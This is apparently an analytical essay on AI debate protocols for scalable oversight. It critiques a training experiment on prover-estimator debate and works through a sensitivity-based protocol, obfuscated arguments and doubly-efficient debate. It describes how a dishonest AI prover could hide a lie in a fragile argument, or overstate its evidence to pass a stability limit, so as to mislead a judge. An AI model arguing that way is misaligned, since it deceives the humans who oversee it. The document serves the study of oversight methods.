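Guan and Hou call the problem an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that a strategy can be an equilibrium of the game even if gradient-based training will not find it. They do not think their results refute prover-estimator debate, but they describe the failures as structural rather than as artefacts of scale or of how faithfully they implemented the protocol.

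Their explanation is a feedback loop. Incoherent subclaims make the judge's verdicts noisy, noisy verdicts make it hard for the estimator to learn, and a poor estimator gives the prover unreliable rewards. Training then gives the prover no incentive to produce better subclaims. This is a plausible problem for any version of the protocol, because the theorems describe competent players, and neither player is competent when training starts.

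But the experiment does not separate this loop from simpler explanations. Guan and Hou's own list of limitations includes small models, little computing power, shallow debates and no direct supervision of the subclaims. The runs with larger models do little to rule out scale, since 120 iterations on the same schedule would give the 8B prover only 24 updates. Nor did they test obfuscation, since they built no set of arguments with hidden flaws. They say that bridging the gap will probably take additional structure, supervision or constraints, and propose six steps:

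1. **Check the judge.** Use final claims that a program can verify, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, and begin training only once the verdicts are stable.
2. **Measure the subclaims before training.** Collect decompositions from an untrained model, score how well each subclaim fits its parent claim, and keep a clean subset.
3. **Train the estimator alone.** Use the clean subclaims until its Brier score improves and varies less on subclaims it has not seen.
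4. **Restrict the prover's moves.** With the estimator frozen, replace free-form subclaims with fixed types, such as "quote evidence" or "contradiction", and compare the results with unrestricted debate.
5. **Resume joint training cautiously.** Give the estimator many updates for each update of the prover, slow the prover's learning and strengthen its KL penalty.
6. **Test obfuscation.** Only when training is stable, try deep debates with hidden flaws and claims that are much harder to check than to make.

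The order is sensible because each step removes one possible cause of failure before the next begins. A frozen estimator, for example, would show whether the prover can learn against a fixed opponent. The fifth step, slower learning and a stronger KL penalty, fits the reported results less well. Both help when a prover changes too fast for its opponent, but this prover hardly changed. They would make sense only if the earlier steps had given the prover something to learn.

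### Which protocol they tested

The study appeared on 23 June 2026, a month before Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability. The correction does not affect the results, because Guan and Hou did not measure stability under either definition. The differences between their experiment and the game matter much more.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list four features of the protocol that could guide practical experiments, which may need to vary the details. Guan and Hou's design has three of them. The prover chooses both the subclaims and where to go next, the judge decides the final claim directly, and the estimator trains more often than the prover. The design lacks the fourth feature, a reward in every round for predicting whether the estimator's previous probability was too high or too low. In Guan and Hou's description, the prover makes no such prediction and no rule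 combines the answers to the subclaims.

Without a combining rule, the prover has little reason to keep its subclaims relevant. In the theory, the rule takes both the subclaims and their answers as input, so it can return "no" when the subclaims do not support the main claim. A prover that defended its claim about the captain with a fact about the ship's decks would then lose reward in that round. In the experiment as described, the same prover could do well if the estimator was wrong about the decks.

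In the experiment, the prover also doesn't choose its own answer at the start of a debate, although it does in the theory. The answer may instead come from another model or from the list of options, and Guan and Hou describe no way for the prover to reject a wrong one. The prover therefore cannot learn to give correct answers.

The missing predictions also change what the reward curves mean. A prover in the actual protocol can avoid a negative average reward by always saying "about right". A prover whose average stays below zero is therefore either doing worse than one that makes no predictions or playing a different game from the protocol's. A reward near zero doesn't necessarily indicate failure, because even honest play earns very little.

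Guan and Hou's account of the theory differs from the theorems here. They say soundness guarantees that a dishonest prover's expected reward is negative, but the theorem only limits it to a small amount that may be positive. They also equate stability with being "s-supported", which was a separate condition in the original version of the theory and requires s independent pieces of evidence for every human judgement in the argument. To reflect stability, they had the judge check each final claim several times, but one model is likely to repeat its mistakes across checks. They leave open how far errors in the subclaims can spread to the main claim.

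The estimator's training labels may also have been wrong. Guan and Hou write that the judge's verdict on the final subclaim "induces correctness labels for the path of subclaims" and decides whether the main answer is correct. If they passed the verdict upwards, the claim about the captain would have been labelled true because a fact about the decks was true. Elsewhere they describe the labels as the judge's verdicts on the individual subclaims, which would avoid this problem. The paper does not make clear which method they used.

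### Whether the theorem's conditions held

Even a faithful implementation can only be expected to behave as the theorems describe if it meets their conditions.

| Condition | Status in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Stable decompositions | Not met in the printed debate, and otherwise unmeasured |
| Subclaims that the prover can answer | Unmeasured, and doubtful for such small models |
| An estimator close to its best reply | Not met |
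| Enough estimator capacity | Unclear |
| Correct verdicts on the final claims | Doubtful, since Guan and Hou report noisy feedback |

The estimator's accuracy is indirect evidence on whether the prover could answer its own subclaims. The estimator began as a copy of the same model and could read the passage, but reached only about 0.6 accuracy after training. A prover of the same size probably knew little more, so it may have been unable to play honestly in the sense the theorem requires, whatever the rewards were.

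The estimator's capacity is harder to assess. Guan and Hou do not describe anything like the repeated calls to the prover's strategy that the soundness proof relies on, and they do not report the number of subclaims or rounds, which the size bound depends on. An estimator smaller than that bound might still have been large enough.

Completeness requires stable decompositions and subclaims that the prover can answer, and this prover probably had neither. Soundness requires a well-adapted estimator, which was also missing. The theorems therefore do not apply to these runs, so the results are not evidence against them.

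### Protocol, implementation or optimiser

The experiment shows a failure of the whole implementation, including the choice of model, the rewards and the amount of training, and does not isolate the optimiser as the cause. It gives no evidence that honesty fails to win at equilibrium, because there is no sign that the models came near one.

The estimator's results are the best reason to doubt the diagnosis of an incentive–optimisation mismatch. An estimator minimises its expected Brier score by reporting the true probability, so its incentive was simple and correct as long as its labels were. The prover hardly changed, so the subclaims came from a nearly constant source and the estimator's task was close to ordinary supervised learning, with little strategic play. When supervised learning fails under these conditions, the likely causes are bad labels, too little data, poor training settings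 or a model that can't do the task. The estimator also gave its probabilities as written numbers, not through repeated samples or word probabilities, which may have made the task harder.

The direct-answer baseline could have helped to identify the cause. Guan and Hou describe a version that earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If a 1B model had failed to improve on that reward after 20 updates, the problem would have been mainly the model or the amount of training. If it had improved, the debate rewards would have been the likely cause.

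Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate training, tests protocols with best-of-N sampling before committing to reinforcement learning. This takes less compute and requires no training. The group generates many attempts at the same question, selects those that the protocol rewards most and checks whether they are more accurate. Applying this test to Guan and Hou's rewards would separate two explanations that their training curves do not distinguish. If the highest-rewarded debates were no more honest than the rest, a better optimiser would not help. If they were more honest, the rewards would favour honesty and the training would have failed to optimise for them.

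There appears to be no published replication of the experiment and no second attempt to train language models on the full protocol. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reviewed experiments with debating language models and named three, all from 2023 and 2024, before the protocol existed. Arcadia Alignment still lists protocols that split problems into subclaims as future work. The choice of reading task probably does not fully explain Guan and Hou's result, because *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports gains from debate training on QuALITY under a different protocol, in which the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

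## Constraining the prover to arguments that survive small errors

The estimator in Guan and Hou's experiment never learned to give useful probabilities, and a prover that debates a poor estimator gets poor feedback. Li and colleagues propose a protocol in which the opponent calculates how easily a few errors could overturn the prover's argument, instead of estimating probabilities. The opponent then either wins immediately or picks one subclaim at random to pursue. This protocol is supported only by theory so far, but its guarantees are stronger and its opponent has almost nothing to learn.

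### The rules

The prover begins by answering a yes-or-no question. Each round then has three steps:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into q subclaims and says of each one whether it is true or false. If the agreed combining rule, applied to these answers, does not give the prover's answer to the current claim, the prover loses.
2. The opponent computes ρ, which measures how sensitive the combining rule is to errors in those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses.
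3. Otherwise, the opponent draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the next round is about that subclaim.

After d rounds, the judge decides the last subclaim, and the prover wins if its stated answer matches the verdict. The prover must commit to all q answers before it learns which one the opponent will pick, so it cannot change them afterwards to hide a false step.

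Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that does social science research and has to defend a statistical assumption. Suppose everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the 99 published studies on it are correct and support it. Each subclaim is that a particular study is correct and supports the assumption, and the main claim is true if at least 50 subclaims are true.

The prover says that 66 of the studies pass. If the main claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the prover's 66 claims are false. An opponent that knows nothing about the studies can therefore pick one of these claims at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of choosing a false one.

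If the prover says that only 50 studies pass, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority, and a random pick finds it with probability 1/50. The value of ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, in the first case and 50 in the second. With a limit of 4, the prover loses the second debate immediately.

A prover that counts k supporting studies has ρ = k/(k − 49), which is at most 4 only when k is 66 or more. Limiting ρ to 4 therefore turns this majority vote into a two-thirds rule.

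### Fractional block sensitivity

The opponent needs a general way to compute ρ for combining rules other than a majority vote. We call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing the prover's answers to exactly those subclaims would change the result of the combining rule. In the example with 66 supporting studies, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block.

Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w<sub>B</sub> of at least zero, and the program looks for the largest possible total:

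maximise Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, where for every subclaim i, the blocks containing i have a total weight of at most 1.

This total measures how well a liar can hide errors. Suppose the liar picks a block B of subclaims with probability w<sub>B</sub>/ρ and falsifies the subclaims in it. The lie always changes the main answer, but each subclaim is false with probability at most 1/ρ. When ρ is large, the liar can change the main answer even though any given subclaim is unlikely to be false.

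Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight t<sub>i</sub> of at least zero to each subclaim:

minimise Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>, where for every sensitive block B, the subclaims in B have a total weight of at least 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as packing and hitting. The first packs in as much weight on blocks as it can without overloading any subclaim, and the dual spreads as little weight as it can over the subclaims while still hitting every block. Any solution to the first program has a total no larger than any solution to the dual, because

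Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub> Σ<sub>i∈B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>B∋i</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>.

The first step holds because each block contains subclaims with a total weight of at least 1, and the last because each subclaim lies in blocks with a total weight of at most 1. If the two totals are equal, both solutions must be optimal.

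Let t<sub>i</sub> be 1/17 for each of the 66 studies that the prover counts as supporting and 0 for the other 33. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1, and the t<sub>i</sub> sum to 66/17. In the first program, we can give the same weight to every set of 17 studies drawn from the 66, scaled so that the sets containing any one study have a total weight of 1. Adding these totals over the 66 studies gives 66 and counts each set 17 times, so the total weight of the sets is also 66/17.

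The opponent picks subclaim i with probability t<sub>i</sub>/ρ, which here is 1/66 for each supporting study. Every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1, so the opponent picks a subclaim from any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ.

Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs (2018), in *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity*, place ρ between two whole-number measures. The first is the largest number of sensitive blocks with no studies in common, which is 3 here because 66 studies can contain three separate sets of 17 but not four. The second is the size of the smallest set of studies that would prove the majority outright, which is 50. Proving the claim would therefore mean checking 50 studies, but because ρ is only 3.9, a single random check has about a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie.

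The table gives ρ for some simple arguments.

| Combining rule | The prover's answers | ρ | How the opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | 66 true | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 | 1/66 for each of the 66 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 true | 50 | 1/50 for each of the 50 |
| All q must be true | All true | q | 1/q for each |
| All q must be true | One false, the rest true | 1 | Always the one said to be false |
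| Part 1 and at least two of parts 2, 3 and 4 | All true | 2.5 | 0.4 for part 1, 0.2 for each other part |

The last row shows why the opponent cannot always pick parts with equal probability. A liar can overturn the claim by falsifying either part 1 alone or two of the other parts. With the probabilities in the table, the opponent finds either kind of lie with probability 0.4. If it picked evenly among the four parts, it would find a false part 1 with probability only 0.25.

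The rows for "all q must be true" show why the prover loses when it falsely claims that x is prime. It says that all ten intervals are free of factors, so ρ is 10, and it loses under a limit of 4. A true claim of the same form would also lose. The opposite claim is that x is composite because one particular interval contains a factor. This claim has a ρ of 1, but a prover could make it only if it knew roughly where a factor was.

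Brown-Cohen and colleagues define ρ for prover-estimator debate at the true answers to the subclaims, which possibly no one in the debate knows. Li and colleagues compute ρ at the answers the prover has stated, so the opponent can check it without knowing the true ones.

### How random picks catch a wrong answer

Suppose the prover's answer to the main claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims it answered wrongly in the first round. The opponent doesn't know B, and the prover may not either.

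B contains at least one subclaim, because if every answer were right, the combining rule would give the correct answer to the main claim, whereas the rules require it to give the prover's answer, which is wrong. B is also a sensitive block, because reversing the answers in B makes every answer right and so changes the rule's result. B's weight is therefore at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most the agreed limit, ρ, since otherwise the prover would already have lost. The opponent therefore picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

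If it does, the prover has to defend another wrong answer in the next round, and the same argument applies. After d rounds, the judge faces a small claim that the prover has answered wrongly with a probability of at least

(1/ρ)<sup>d</sup> = ρ<sup>−d</sup>.

This holds whatever has happened earlier in the debate, so the prover gains nothing by adapting its argument to earlier picks.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, each run catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64. An honest prover with a suitable argument wins every run, so one loss is enough to reject an answer. The chance that a wrong answer survives 293 runs is at most (63/64)<sup>293</sup>, just under 1%. A full tree with 99 subclaims per claim has 99³ = 970,299 endpoints.

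| Limit on ρ | Rounds | Chance of catching a wrong answer, at least | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 35 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/64 | 293 |
| 10 | 3 | 1/1,000 | 4,603 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/4,096 | 18,861 |
| 99 | 3 | 1/970,299 | about 4.5 million |

In the last row, all 99 subclaims must be true at every level. Random picks are useless there, because checking the whole tree would take fewer verdicts. When q is 99 and ρ is 4, the number of runs grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of endpoints. Li and colleagues describe the choice of limit as a trade-off, because a higher limit admits more delicate arguments but makes them more work to verify.

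The honest prover has comparatively little to do. It must answer every subclaim on the path the debate takes, which is 3 × 99 = 297 answers in one run.

### What changes for training

In prover-estimator debate, soundness holds on average over many questions, and the opponent has to adapt to the prover's strategy. The proof above applies to each question separately and uses the same opponent against every prover. A user with one important question could run the debate 293 times on that question and reject the answer if the prover lost any of them. Soundness here also doesn't depend on whether the question resembles those in training, because the opponent's calculation is the same for unfamiliar questions. If the developer drops the debate after training and uses only the prover's answers, this protection is lost.

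Li and colleagues say that following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both players. This is exactly true for a prover that has an honest argument within the limit, because it wins with certainty against any opponent. It is only approximately true for the opponent. An opponent that knew the prover always put its lie in the first study would do better to pick that study every time. But picking at random over 293 runs already catches any wrong answer at least 99% of the time, so no other strategy could improve on it by more than one percentage point.

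Research on auctions is a reason to be cautious about Li and colleagues' untested claim that dominant strategies are easier to train for. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and bidding what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) had two learning programs bid against each other many times, one valuing the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. Both used a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards bids that would have earned more. Truthful bids would have led to a price of 0.5, but the average price was about 0.27. The program with the higher value soon won every auction, so the other program earned nothing from any bid below 0.5, and the algorithm no longer pushed it towards truthful bids.

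As in the toy debate at the start, a strategy can be dominant and still earn no more than its rivals against the opponent it meets in training. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that learners of a similar kind reach truthful bidding if they begin by exploring, while their opponents' bids still vary enough for truthful bids to earn more. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), once payments between the bidders make one bid strictly better than all the others, a regret-minimising bidder learns to make only that bid.

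The sensitivity-based protocol can avoid this problem because the opponent can be a short program, rather than a learner, that does the calculation and draws the random numbers. Against that program, a wrong answer loses at least 1 debate in 64 and an honest argument loses none, so honesty is strictly better by a margin that doesn't shrink as the prover changes. I think this stable margin helps training more than dominance itself, since with dominance alone the prover's rewards would still depend on an opponent that changes over time.

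If the prover answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly, its average payoff is at most 1 − γ/64, while honest arguments would have earned 1. A prover within α of the best payoff therefore has γ ≤ 64α. To guarantee correct answers on 99% of the questions, this bound requires the prover to come within about 0.00016 of the best payoff. With the same ρ = 4 and d = 3, the margin for prover-estimator debate was about 0.000008, which is twenty times smaller.

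Results about learning in general games are less reassuring than this calculation. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that dominated strategies die out under a class of reinforcement-learning dynamics. But *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) constructs learners whose regret vanishes quickly even though every player uses a strictly dominated strategy in every round. This can't happen when one fixed strategy is best in every round by at least 1/64, because a learner that kept avoiding it would have a regret of at least 1/64. The bigger uncertainty is whether reinforcement learning on a language model achieves low regret at all. These theorems apply to learners that choose from a given set of strategies, while a language model has to discover how to construct an honest argument before it can be rewarded for one.

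A developer might still want a trained critic, because a good one could find flaws much faster than random picks. Using the calculated picks in a random half of debates would preserve a guarantee of at least 1/128 per debate, even if the trained critic became useless.

With the calculated opponent, this procedure is hardly a debate in the ordinary sense, since one side makes arguments and the other makes random choices. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater. It studies computations that consult human judgement many times and whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. For such computations, one untrusted prover can convince a verifier that checks human judgement only about 1/ε times, provided the prover's computing power is limited.

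Li and colleagues show that this robustness condition is a special case of theirs, in which every answer gets the same weight. In the example of the 99 studies, equal weights of 1/17 would total 99/17, or about 5.8. The optimal weights are zero for the 33 studies that the prover does not rely on, so the total falls to 3.9. The approaches also differ in a way that matters for language models. Chen and colleagues' method requires the whole computation to be laid out in advance, while a prover in the sensitivity-based protocol can decompose each claim when the debate reaches it.

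### A faint signal for well-hidden lies

As in prover-estimator debate, the training signal weakens quickly as debates get deeper, because the guaranteed margin between honesty and lying is only ρ<sup>−d</sup>. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol limited to querying human judgement can do substantially better on such arguments, so strengthening the signal requires a lower ρ or fewer rounds.

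Even a 1/64 chance of catching a lie is small for common training methods. Suppose a prover trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at the same question, and each contains a lie that the opponent catches with probability 1/64. There is a 0.88 probability that all eight attempts win, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. With three attempts per question, as in Guan and Hou's experiment, the probability is 0.95.

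The 1/64 figure applies only to the best-hidden lies, and a model at the start of training is unlikely to hide its lies well. If the prover says that 66 studies support the claim when only 20 do, it is wrong about at least 46 of the 66, and the opponent finds one of these errors 70% of the time. A prover that lies this carelessly in all three rounds loses about a third of its debates. Training would therefore penalise clumsy lies strongly at first, and the penalty would weaken as the remaining lies got closer to the minimum needed to change the answer.

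Rejecting an answer after a single loss also requires very consistent verdicts. If the judge misjudges a random 1% of the final subclaims, an honest prover loses at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. The developer would have to count losses instead. An honest prover would lose about 1% of its debates, and a dishonest prover that hides its lie well would lose at least 2.5%. Telling the two apart with 99% reliability takes roughly 1,500 runs.

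### What the calculation leaves out

The linear program can be very large because it has a constraint for each sensitive block, and q subclaims have 2<sup>q</sup> − 1 possible blocks. That is about a million for 20 subclaims, which a computer can handle, and about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> for 99. Even if the opponent considers only the smallest sensitive blocks, the example of the 66 studies has about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> of them. Li and colleagues bound the time that the honest prover needs, but neither of their theorems about the protocol bounds the time that the opponent needs to solve the program. *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* gives an algorithm for block sensitivity, a closely related measure that uses whole-number weights. It takes time O(N<sup>2.322</sup> log N), where N = 2<sup>q</sup>. This is also exponential in q, but the algorithm covers every possible set of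 answers, and the opponent needs only the one the prover has given.

For familiar combining rules, the opponent does not need to solve the program. All 66 studies play the same role in the majority vote, so they can all have the same weight, and a single division gives the answer. The proof also works with any weights that give every sensitive block at least 1 and add up to no more than the limit, even if they are not optimal. A developer could therefore limit the prover to a fixed list of combining rules with known weights, much as Guan and Hou suggest restricting it to fixed types of subclaim.

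A harder problem is checking that the subclaims determine the main claim. Suppose there are 300 published studies, only 120 of which support the statistical assumption. The prover lists 99 of them, 66 that support the assumption and 33 that do not, and presents the list as complete. Every subclaim is true and ρ is below 4. The error is in the choice of studies, so checking a random subclaim will never find it. The proof rules this out by assuming that correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct answer to the main claim.

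Li and colleagues handle this through the combining rule, which must reject any decomposition whose link to the main claim a person cannot easily verify, even if the link is sound. A prover that offers such a decomposition loses. A debate with three rounds therefore needs human judgement, or a trusted substitute for it, on three links as well as on the final subclaim. The drifting subclaims in Guan and Hou's experiment suggest that these checks would find many bad links. Calculating sensitivity would not have helped with a fact about a ship's decks that had no bearing on whether the captain lied.

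The limit on ρ can also reward small lies in support of a correct answer. Suppose 60 of the 99 studies support the assumption, so the right answer is yes. The honest argument has ρ = 60/11, or about 5.5, and loses at once under a limit of 4. A prover that falsely counts six more studies as support passes the test. The opponent picks one of those six with probability 1/11, and the proof then guarantees only a 1/16 chance of catching the prover in the remaining two rounds. A prover that exaggerates this way could therefore lose as few as one debate in 176.

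This doesn't break the soundness guarantee, because the main answer is correct. But training on such questions would teach the prover to overstate its evidence. If the correct answer has no argument within the limit, a prover that has to say something could do best by defending the wrong answer, which might win up to 63 out of 64 single debates. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy only on questions where the prover can find an honest argument that passes the test.

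## Whether honest arguments can meet the stability requirement

A limit on ρ stops liars from using fragile arguments to escape detection, but it also rejects honest arguments that are fragile. How much this matters depends on how often a true claim also has a more stable argument that the prover can find. The completeness theorems assume that such an argument exists.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes raised the problem in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post. She admired the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into subclaims. She had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem. A protocol can be made sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that doesn't solve the hard part, which is telling certain honest arguments from the dishonest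 ones that resemble them.

In the primality example, the honest debater relies on a proof that the primality test works, and the dishonest debater relies on the claim that no interval contains a factor. Each argument fails if any part fails, so a limit on ρ can't distinguish them by structure.

Another difference, according to Barnes, is that debaters who understood the mathematics could quickly find a false step in the proof if it had one, but nobody can quickly find the false interval. She would like a protocol that accepts large, fragile arguments when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one.

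*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt at this. The opponent chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the prover whether the product has a factor in some interval. The opponent knows the answer, so it can expose a prover that only pretends to be able to answer such questions. But this requires test questions that the prover can't distinguish from the real ones, and sometimes these are too hard to make. For example, making a proof-of-work puzzle together with its solution can be as hard as solving one. The idea also needs a precise account of when two questions are equally difficult, which nobody has supplied.

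Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, thought that Barnes was underrating the new result. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that these arguments threatened only completeness. I think both are right. Rejecting true answers is much safer than rewarding false ones, but the protocol still fails on the best-known examples of obfuscation.

### Whether fragile arguments deserve suspicion

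Li and colleagues consider the limit on ρ a natural restriction. They say we should be very suspicious of an argument if every step relies on fuzzy human judgement and a small change in the evidence could overturn it. Their suspicion is reasonable, because if an argument has 50 essential steps and a judge has an independent 99% chance of being right about each, the judge has only a 61% chance of being right about all of them.

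Adding judges can partly solve this problem. If three judges err independently and the majority decides, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and all 50 verdicts are right 98.5% of the time. Extra judges don't help with mistakes they all share, so shared mistakes are a stronger reason for doubt than independent ones.

This defence concerns what the judge can reasonably believe, whereas Barnes's concern is what the debaters know. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident without being able to write down an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. Their confidence may rest on concepts and instincts from long experience. A judge may be sensible to reject the fragile, layperson's version of the argument, but the prover then gets no reward for a correct answer it had good reason to give.

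The second reply is that an honest prover needs only one stable argument for each question, however many fragile ones it also knows. The prover must also be able to answer that argument's subclaims. Irving stressed this condition in his exchange with Barnes because, without it, one could create stability artificially by rewriting the problem in algebraic terms, which would produce plenty of evidence that the prover couldn't evaluate.

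However, the prover may know only fragile arguments. Barnes thinks such cases are easy to find, and mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A model that has read a lot of text in two languages, but no translations between them, might still learn to translate. Its reasons for choosing one translation could be spread across millions of sentences, with no compact argument that a judge could follow.

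### Proofs and bodies of evidence

Barnes understood the 2025 definition of stability to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows these arguments, but a claim that needs all q of its parts has ρ = q. A claim with two essential parts therefore has ρ = 2, which is within a limit of 4.

The factor ρ multiplies across rounds. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps and the prover keeps splitting it in half. Each split has ρ = 2, but reaching a single step takes ten rounds, which gives 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Splitting it into 32 parts twice gives 32<sup>2</sup>, which is also 1,024. However the prover divides the proof, a random check finds a single false step with probability 1/1,024, so random checking saves no work. This isn't a problem for a nine-step proof. Barnes similarly said that stability and compactness trade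 off, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the argument reveals who is dishonest.

Arguments for empirical claims can be much more stable. When two-thirds of the studies support a majority claim, ρ stays at about 4 whether there are 99 studies or 9,999.

Many real arguments combine robust evidence with essential steps. Suppose the claim about 99 studies, 66 of them favourable, also depends on one statistical calculation. Its ρ rises from 3.9 to 4.9, because each essential step adds 1. With ten such steps, ρ is 13.9. If each of three rounds has ten such steps instead of none, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls from about 1 in 59 to about 1 in 2,700. A few essential steps can therefore make an argument impractical to check even when it rests mostly on robust evidence.

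### Votes over independent evidence

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a general way to make arguments stable, based on John von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote. If the claims at the bottom of an argument have enough independent evidence, the prover can support each claim with several pieces of evidence and settle it by majority vote among them.

If a claim needs two parts to be true, and the estimator gives each part an independent 10% chance of being false, the claim has a 19% chance of being false. If each part instead rests on a majority vote among three independent pieces of evidence, each with a 10% chance of being false, then each part has a 2.8% chance of being false and the claim has a 5.5% chance. This is lower than the 10% error rate of the evidence, so further levels of argument need not magnify the error.

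The benefit of voting depends on the pieces failing independently. If the three pieces are always right or wrong together, the vote fails 10% of the time, as often as a single piece. The corrected definition of stability allows the estimator to treat their failures as simultaneous, so voting doesn't help under that definition. For the two-part claim, a vote of three on each part raises ρ from 2 to 3, because the votes fail more often when the estimator concentrates the probability of error on two pieces at a time. The July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues still mentions the voting technique in its introduction but no longer contains the construction.

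Votes would help again only if the rules stopped the estimator from claiming that the pieces fail together. That is safe only when the pieces are independent. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could present the same doubtful evidence in three forms, and the estimator would have to give the vote a 97.2% chance of being right when the correct figure was 90%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that with voting, both safety and usefulness depend on independence, and that their protocol doesn't check for it.

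A judge may also find it hard to check whether evidence is independent. Three trials could each report that caffeine improves students' exam results. They might share some students, a flawed exam or a piece of analysis code, and a judge who read all three carefully could miss this. A claim of independence is wrong if the evidence shares even one important source of error, so it can be as fragile as the arguments it was supposed to repair. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

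### How many checks a fragile argument needs

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that limits how much a cleverer protocol can reduce the checking needed to accept fragile arguments. They consider an argument tree with d levels in which every decomposition has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the human judge answers a different question at every endpoint. They treat the judge as a black box, so a protocol can obtain verdicts but can't inspect how the judge reaches them.

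The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, the main claim is true. In the other, the verdicts on some set of endpoints are reversed, which makes the claim false, while the prover argues exactly as before. The opponent and judge can tell the worlds apart only by asking about an endpoint in that set. Li and colleagues show that, however the two choose their m questions, some such set exists that they will hit with probability at most

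m/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

They need at least 0.98 × ρ<sup>d</sup> questions to be right at least 99% of the time in both worlds, which is 63 questions when ρ = 4 and d = 3. The sensitivity-based protocol took 293 runs to catch a wrong answer 99% of the time, so a better protocol could reduce the number by a constant factor, but it would still grow with ρ<sup>d</sup>.

The m questions include those that the opponent answers itself by predicting the judge's answers. The theorem therefore limits the combined work of opponent and judge, so a protocol can still use very little human time if the opponent does most of the checking.

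The bound also depends on its assumptions. If many endpoints contain the same question, one verdict settles them all. The theorem lets the prover use any strategy, so a protocol might do better by exploiting the limits on a real prover's computing power. The theorem also covers only a given argument tree, so the prover could still look for a more stable one.

Li and colleagues also ask whether a protocol could use what is inside the black box. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows how powerful this can be in ordinary computation, since it lets a single untrusted prover convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The verifier rewrites the problem as equations between polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point of a large enough number system, so a lie that affected only one hidden step can be detected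 at almost any point the verifier picks.

This method must evaluate every part of the computation at the new points, including the human judgements. A judge can say whether a library is version 2 or version 3, which the protocol can record as 0 or 1. But evaluating the polynomial might require the judge's verdict at 17, and there is no corresponding question to ask a human. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods will work for human judgement, because one would essentially have to "read the code" behind it. They leave open whether some weaker departure from the black-box assumption would help.

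### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate accepts fragile arguments by giving up recursive decomposition. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this method with a review of research on caffeine and learning. An AI system follows instructions to find the relevant studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis.

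The prover's written record includes what it predicts a human would say about each study's methods, and the judge checks only the step the opponent disputes. When human verdicts vary, the prover predicts the probability of each verdict, and the judge answers the disputed question several times to test the prediction.

Obfuscation fails here because a human can judge each written step and the opponent can check them all. To defend the false primality claim about a 2,048-bit number, the prover would have to write out roughly 2<sup>1024</sup> trial divisions. The honest prover only has to run a primality test and write out the proof that the test works. Doubly-efficient debate therefore handles the cryptographic example, which the stability requirement does not.

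The disadvantage is the length of the record. The lengths compare as follows for the earlier tree with 99 subclaims per claim, ρ = 4 and three rounds.

| Method | Honest arguments it accepts | Prover's work | Human verdicts on final claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based debate, 293 runs | Those within the limit on ρ | At most 87,021 answers | 293 |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Any that the prover can write out in full | 970,299 written steps | 1 |

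At this size, stability cuts the prover's work by about 90% but requires many more human verdicts. With six rounds, the sensitivity-based prover gives about 11 million answers over 18,861 runs, while the full record has about 940 billion steps. Recursive debate becomes worthwhile when arguments are too large to write out.

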